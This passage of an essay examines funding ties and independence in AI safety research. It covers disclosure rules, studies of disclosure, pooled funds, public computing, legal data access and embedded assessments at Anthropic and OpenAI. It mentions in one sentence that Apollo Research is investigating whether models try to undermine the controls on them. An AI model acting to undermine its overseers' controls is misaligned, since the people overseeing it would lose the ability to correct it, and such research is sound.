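In a ProMarket interview with Andy Shi, Giorgio Monti of Tilburg University said that he and fellow competition law scholars had surveyed experts around the world. Very few of the jurisdictions covered had disclosure rules, and those rules were mostly vague. In the Netherlands, Monti said, the research framework requires academics to stay independent and to publish findings that a funder dislikes. He hopes that readers would worry less about funding if they knew such safeguards existed. The Dutch rule addresses funders' influence more directly than a funding statement does, but it would not stop a professor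 from choosing a topic less likely to upset a funder.

### One paper with four ties

Suppose Ruth Haddow, the invented professor, and a colleague report that a frontier lab's new safeguards stop 98 percent of attacks. A year earlier, the lab gave Haddow's group an unrestricted gift of $150,000. It also gave the group $20,000 in API credits for the tests. One of Haddow's former doctoral students works at the lab. Her colleague owns a tiny stake, worth $8,000, in a start-up that sells similar safeguards.

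The table shows what readers would learn if the authors followed each venue's rules. A philosophy journal probably wouldn't publish such a technical paper, but its rule is useful for comparison.

| Tie | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR | FAccT, 2022 rule | *Philosophy of Science* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Yes | Yes, briefly | Only if the authors raise it | Yes | Yes, as a relevant tie |
| API credits | Yes | Probably | Only if the authors raise it | Yes | Yes |
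| Former student | No | Only if the authors think it matters | Only if the authors raise it | Probably not | Perhaps, as a personal relationship |
| Start-up shares | Unclear | Yes, if the authors see the connection | Only if the authors raise it | Yes | Yes, if relevant |

Even at NeurIPS, readers would probably not learn how large the gift was, because the sample statements name funders but not amounts. "Donation from Company X" could mean $500 or most of the group's budget.

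The conflict check would stop Haddow's former student from reviewing the paper, but the student's colleagues at the lab could still review it unless Haddow had listed the lab as a conflicting institution.

Whether the co-author must report the shares depends on who funds the research, though the co-author's incentive is the same either way. If the two professors had only an NSF grant, the shares could go undisclosed, because $8,000 is below the reporting threshold. With a grant from the National Institutes of Health, the co-author would have to report the shares at any value, because the start-up is private.

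### The philosophers' open letter

In July 2026 Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, and Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of conflicts of interest. O'Connor said that the previous five years had brought "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy", according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). About 170 people had signed the letter by the time O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

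The letter asked for more disclosure than NeurIPS does. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* quotes its list of relevant ties, which includes jobs, consulting, grants and investments. The list also covers past affiliations, unpaid consulting, access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Under such a rule, Haddow would have to disclose the credits and the shares, and perhaps the former student.

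O'Connor and Callender described disclosure norms in philosophy as "basically non-existent", which is a slight overstatement because some journals, such as *Philosophy of Science*, already had rules. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* also requires authors to disclose conflicts, but it tells them not to name their funders until it has accepted the paper, because a funder's name could reveal the author's identity to reviewers (JESP's *Publication Ethics and Policies*). NeurIPS and ICML also hide funding information from reviewers, so anonymous review is not a good reason to hide it from readers.

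Patrick Lin, a philosopher who also teaches in California and has industry ties, signed the letter but worried about the burden of disclosure. The NSF already asks applicants about their collaborations and affiliations, each of which needs its own entry on a form. Lin asked whether an AI conference that pays a speaker's travel costs counts as an affiliation, and said it would probably be impossible to work out who had sponsored 20 years of trips. Limiting disclosure to the past 36 months would solve most of that problem. NeurIPS already lists travel support among its examples, which suggests that reporting it is feasible.

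Lin's question about where disclosure should stop is harder. If the aim is to reveal what might sway an author, religion and politics could qualify too, and *Science* asks authors about personal beliefs that might interfere with an unbiased publication process. O'Connor replied that industry is different because companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product. Lin thought some religions and political parties do much the same. He also feared that governments or members of the public could use the disclosures against authors, and suggested starting with ties that people are already expected to report by law or academic custom.

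The two even disagreed about their own state's rules. O'Connor said California professors must disclose privately funded travel, while Lin said most need not unless the trip is part of a research grant. If two experienced professors disagree about this, a doctoral student filling in a form for the first time is unlikely to know what to disclose. Another commenter asked what researchers should do if they had signed non-disclosure agreements with a company, but nobody answered.

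Victor Kumar agreed that authors should disclose company money, but in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* he objected to the clause on personal relationships and to the letter's call for retroactive disclosures, which would apply a new norm to authors who had submitted their work under the old one. He also thought a failure to disclose might deserve a correction instead of a retraction. He worried most that journals might one day ban authors with industry funding.

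Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure but asked about the same possibility. Callender answered that the letter called for transparency, not for cutting ties, though he thought cutting ties was warranted in special cases such as tobacco. Kumar asked whether Callender considered AI companies less harmful than tobacco or oil companies and, if not, why the letter asked only for transparency. It was a fair question, and Callender did not reply to it in the discussion.

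A staff member at *The Journal of Philosophy* soon replied under the post that the editors would consider the letter before they reopened submissions the next month. The journal had closed to new papers in January because of a backlog and planned to reopen on 17 August (The Journal of Philosophy). In its instructions from before the letter, the journal told authors to remove personal acknowledgements and did not ask about conflicts of interest (The Journal of Philosophy).

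No philosophy journal appears to have announced a new rule on company ties since then. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published a new policy in October, but it concerns how authors, referees and editors may use AI (BJPS (2026)). Journals have also had to deal with AI-written submissions, which editors may find more urgent than a handful of authors with company grants.

### Does disclosure help?

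The best-known experiment on disclosure, published by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, found that disclosure backfired. Some participants guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. Others, acting as advisers, saw the jar up close and suggested a figure. One group of advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate. The rest earned more if the guesses were high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this.

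| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guesses, kept secret | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. Guessers who knew about the conflict went about $6 below the advice instead of $3, but this did not make up for the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who did not know about it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and that some did it to cancel out the discount they expected.

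Safety researchers have reputations to lose, and others may be able to repeat their tests. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment faced neither risk and were playing for small sums. But researchers also make judgements that readers can't easily check, such as how strongly to word a conclusion. An author who has disclosed a company's gift might feel entitled to word the conclusion slightly more in the company's favour.

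Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In experiments published in 2013, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure eased when the information came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Most readers of a paper decide in private, so the pressure is more of a concern when a professor advises a minister in person. An official could reduce it by sending the minister a list of the professor's ties before the meeting.

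Doctors take account of funding statements, though perhaps too crudely. In a 2012 study led by Aaron Kesselheim, 269 American physicians read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding source. The odds that physicians would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. They discounted rigorous company trials as well as weak ones. If ministers read AI safety papers this way, they could ignore a sound warning because a lab had paid for it.

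Peer reviewers may not react to disclosures at all. In a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reported in 2019, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues told some reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest and didn't tell others. Across roughly 3,000 reviews, both groups rated the papers' quality at about 2.7 out of 5 on average. This suggests that NeurIPS and ICML lose little by hiding funding from reviewers, but also that they can't rely on reviewers to correct for it.

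Shi's interview describes a more recent test by John Barrios and colleagues, who showed economists and members of the public descriptions of papers with possible conflicts of interest. The public discounted the papers most. Experts discounted papers in their own field less than papers in other fields, perhaps because they find it hard to believe that a colleague is biased. Magali Eben, a competition law scholar at the University of Glasgow, told Shi that she does the opposite, because in her own field she knows who probably has undisclosed funding. Monti pointed out that experts may know that an author has often disagreed with a funder. The experts' milder reaction could therefore come from either loyalty or better information.

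Eben also doubted that journals could apply a fixed discount to funded papers, since nobody knows how large it should be. Readers of funding statements in AI safety papers have the same problem. A company's name is a reason to be careful, but readers can't tell from it whether the company influenced the choice of test, the wording of the conclusion or nothing at all.

The most hopeful result is that disclosure can lead people to avoid conflicts of interest. In experiments published in 2014, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice as a result. A professor might similarly refuse a consulting fee that would look bad when disclosed. Disclosure is less effective at deterring researchers from accepting access to an unreleased model, which they can't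 get elsewhere.

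## Which safeguards protect independence without ending access?

Safeguards work best when someone other than the company decides who gets money and access. Most arrangements in AI safety research still leave those decisions with the company and limit what it can do afterwards.

The table runs roughly from the weakest measure to the strongest.

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | What it leaves open |
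|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed publication rights | Suppression of results | Harder negotiations | Who gets funded, and to study what |
| Recusal and divestment | Personal profit from a decision or finding | Lost income or shares | The lab's need for grants |
| Payment register | Hidden ties | Paperwork for companies | Ties that everyone can see |
| Pooled fund | A company picking its own researchers | Administration | Companies can stop paying |
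| Public computing | Dependence on a company's computers | Large public spending | Access to closed models |
| Embedded assessment | Judging a company only by what it publishes | Secrecy | The company sets the limits |
| Legal right of access | A company shutting out its critics | Regulators' time | Anything the law doesn't cover |
| Refusing company money | Financial pressure from companies | Lost research | Other funders' preferences |

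### Contracts and personal interests

A contractual right to publish has very little downside, and without one a sponsor may be able to suppress findings. Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, tested the thyroid drug Synthroid under a contract that let the drug's maker block publication. Dong found that cheaper versions worked just as well. The company threatened legal action, and in January 1995 Dong withdrew the paper shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it. The paper appeared two years later.

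A right to publish doesn't protect choices made before there are results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study by an MIT group of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. The bank reviewed the study's design but, according to the funding statement, had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting. Even if that is true, the review could have changed a question.

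Recusal and divestment deal with personal interests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Universities could apply the same rule to professors who study a company's models. This would be harsh on some, since shares in a private company are hard to sell. Professors also can't postpone the tax on their gains, as US officials can when they have to sell shares to avoid a conflict. And a professor who gives up every share may still run a lab that depends on the same company's grants.

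### A public register of payments

American doctors can't hide drug company payments by failing to disclose them, because the companies have to report them. Under a 2010 law, makers of drugs and medical devices tell the government about nearly everything they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals, consulting fees, research money and shares. The government publishes the amounts and the recipients' names in a database called Open Payments, which lists about $13 billion for 2024. Doctors can dispute an entry before it appears, and companies that leave payments out risk a fine.

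Few patients look at the public records of company payments to doctors. In a national survey led by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and published in 2017, 65 percent of patients had seen a doctor in the past year who had taken company money, but only 5 percent knew whether their own doctor had. Journalists have made better use of the records. In 2018 ProPublica and The New York Times reported that José Baselga, chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had failed to disclose in medical journals that companies had paid him millions of dollars, and he resigned within days.

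A similar register for AI companies would catch much of what authors' own disclosures miss. Meta's research site lists more than a thousand recipients of the company's open awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Although the first figure counts people rather than papers, a thousand researchers would normally have produced far more than 472 papers.

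A register would also show amounts, such as the $150,000 that a frontier lab gave Ruth Haddow, the hypothetical professor. It would have to include gifts made through a university, and someone would have to estimate the dollar value of early access to a model.

### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several companies pay in and somebody else picks the projects. If the companies have no say in the choice, they can't favour researchers whose methods suit them.

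The AI Safety Fund began with a buffer of this kind and then lost part of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. A non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran it with an advisory committee that included outside experts and people from AI companies. Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. The fund still supports outside researchers, but its manager now answers to the companies whose models they may study.

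The Alignment Project is better protected because a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, leads it and selects the projects. It had about £27 million by February 2026, around a fifth of it from OpenAI. OpenAI said its contribution would pay for more of the projects that had already passed the institute's review and would not affect the selection. A professor whose work embarrasses OpenAI can therefore apply again without needing OpenAI's approval. But the institute needs the labs' cooperation to test their models. The fund also covers only alignment and control, so researchers studying people who become dependent on chatbots would have to find money elsewhere.

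Some evidence suggests that changing who pays auditors can change what they report. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors who compete for a company's business may rubber-stamp its work. It suggests that insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator could pay instead, but finds little evidence on how well these would work. One good test comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other inspectors to recheck their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The factories also cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, these results can't be attributed to the pool alone.

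### The Health Effects Institute

The best-known buffer between an industry and its researchers is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines have traditionally each provided about half of its funding. Both needed research that the other would accept. To reassure them, the institute chose Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, as its first chairman.

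One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the institute's studies. A second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews each final report and publishes a commentary with it. The institute publishes all results, regardless of which sponsor they favor, and doesn't recommend policies.

The institute's hardest test came in the 1990s, after a Harvard study of six American cities linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised to keep the participants' records confidential. Harvard let the institute arrange an independent reanalysis instead. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa analysed the confidential records in many other ways and in 2000 broadly confirmed the result. This was probably unwelcome to the car makers, who paid for half of the institute's work.

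An AI version of the institute could copy its two committees and shared funding. It could also copy the institute's handling of private records, since conversation logs raise a similar privacy problem. The reanalysis tested critics' doubts without giving the critics the data.

An AI institute would find it harder than the air pollution institute did to work without its sponsors' permission, because researchers can buy a car and measure its exhaust but can't buy an unreleased model. Its founding agreement would have to guarantee access as well as money. Car makers also had a strong reason to pay, because the government was already regulating exhaust and would act on whatever evidence it had. Air pollution studies can take years, and an AI company may replace its model several times in that period.

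A buffer can also be mostly for show. In 1988 three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, where outside scientists reviewed proposals. But tobacco executives could also approve projects without that review. That would have been harder if a government agency had provided half the funding.

### Public computing

Academics who can use publicly funded computers don't have to ask companies for computing time. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. A government task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full version over six years. The pilot was much smaller and relied partly on gifts from companies. Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and other support, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million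 in credits for research on safety and related topics.

A professor who uses the American resource may therefore still be using a company's gift, but the company doesn't choose the professor. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. That is less than 2 percent of the number Meta said it would buy in 2024, but it is plenty for experiments on open-weight models. Chesterman and Loy want universities to help govern such facilities, so that academic norms of openness shape how the facilities share out computing time.

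Public money can also produce models. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's essay *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier on Security, 2026) praises Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions. Its weights and training data are open, but its makers never meant it to compete with frontier models, so it is no substitute for access to them.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

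In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

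METR had started one assessment inside the company in August, two months before that announcement. The assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), whose title gives METR's main conclusion. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

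Anthropic had even more power over an earlier review, which it could have blocked altogether, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that it redacted nothing. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information that they could reveal. The rules on redaction matter more when outsiders see more, because the company then has more to remove.

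OpenAI set tighter terms in its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It also won the right to publicly explain the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

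That right looked useful in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Other researchers told EconoTimes that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding with so little access (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

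OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but he praised its choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced it to invite them. The weakness of both companies' schemes is that nobody can force the companies to continue them.

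### Could universities get the same terms?

Neither company has named a university as an assessor, but professors can get some of the same rights. The Stanford and Oxford groups that studied summaries of Claude conversations kept control of their conclusions, but they never worked inside Anthropic.

Some of the terms would be awkward for a university. A doctoral student needs a thesis that examiners can read, and a redaction could remove its main evidence. OpenAI's rules also provide for cool-off periods, and few students might volunteer if these kept them from taking a job at the company for a year or two afterwards. METR can send experienced staff for eleven weeks at short notice, but a professor with classes to teach would find it hard to leave for that long.

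A professor could join a non-profit's team while on leave. The non-profit would negotiate access, and the professor would return to teaching without having drawn a company salary. Alternatively, several universities could bargain together and refuse any contract that doesn't give them the right to describe redactions, as METR has. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) notes that academics often negotiate with companies from a weaker position and with less legal help. It calls for access to lawyers and for codes of professional practice. A standard contract would most help smaller universities, which may never have negotiated with a frontier lab.

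### A legal right to data

Access that a company grants voluntarily can end abruptly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes part of the decision about access away from companies. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An academic who wants unpublished data applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the project and can keep the data safe. The research must concern serious risks to society, such as harm to elections or children, and the results must be free to read. If the application meets these conditions, the regulator tells the company to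 provide the data. The company can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to accept the objection.

Under the companies' own schemes, it helps to know somebody at the company. Under Article 40, a commercial tie can disqualify an applicant.

The detailed rules for unpublished data took effect only in October 2025, so it is too early to judge them. The Commission has enforced a separate duty to share public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

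A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that the data is good. In Social Science One, an earlier voluntary scheme, academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook. They had published several papers before they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose politics were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but they warn that it could happen again under the European law. Academics also need some way to check the data they receive.

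Article 40 was written for social media and search, and it covers AI only in part. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But a right to data about that feature would not let anyone test an unreleased model. The EU's AI Act comes closer by allowing the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. Professors could serve as those experts, though the Commission would choose the model and the questions.

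### Should academics refuse company money?

A professor who takes no company money has no grant or shares to protect. In 2021 Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario turned down a $60,000 award from Google to protest its treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team.

Some scholars want whole institutions to be separate from industry. The Leiden Declaration calls for public laboratories for automated mathematics that are "administratively and financially independent from industry". Sanders and Schneier urge universities to shield researchers from corporate interference and to compete for them on the integrity of the university's mission. The best argument for separation is that other safeguards can't reveal which projects a funded professor decided not to start. Even so, the Leiden Declaration also demands legal help, which implies that many academics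 will go on working with companies.

The US National Institutes of Health partly separated its own scientists from industry in 2005 by banning them from consulting for drug companies. In a later survey led by Darren Zinner, the share of scientists with any industry relationship had fallen from 52 to 33 percent, with no effect on the usual measures of research output. Four in five thought the rules were too restrictive. However, these scientists had secure public funding and their own laboratories, which few academics who study AI have.

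Opponents of refusing company money fear that it would leave safety research to company staff. *Studying People to Study AI*, the August 2026 study of safety and ethics researchers, didn't ask directly about refusing money, but its 17 interviewees gave reasons for both positions. Several distrusted the neutrality and rigour of company research. One policy manager, who pays for student fellowships at universities, thought universities offered ethical oversight and neutrality. Others stressed that companies have excellent researchers and data on how people use AI. A governance researcher at a university thought companies doing risky research should become "more academic".

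The study recommends closer partnerships between universities and companies, with non-profits as intermediaries to protect the research from commercial influence. Only one interviewee worked in industry, so the recommendation doesn't just reflect what company staff want.

Refusing company money would hurt some kinds of research much more than others. In the study's survey of 93 researchers, lack of funding was the second-biggest obstacle to research with human participants, after lack of time. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon an experiment on how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. A professor could write many computational papers without company money. Experiments on how chatbots affect their users would suffer most, and independent funding may matter most for these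 experiments.

Academics can accept access from a company without taking its money. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it used the company's internal data and had free use of its models. This is still an industry tie, and Anthropic could end it, but nobody at METR would lose a salary from Anthropic if the company disliked the report.

A university group could work the same way if a public or charitable funder paid its staff. Without such a funder, a tenured professor, whose salary the university pays, can refuse industry money much more easily than a doctoral student whose stipend depends on the next grant.
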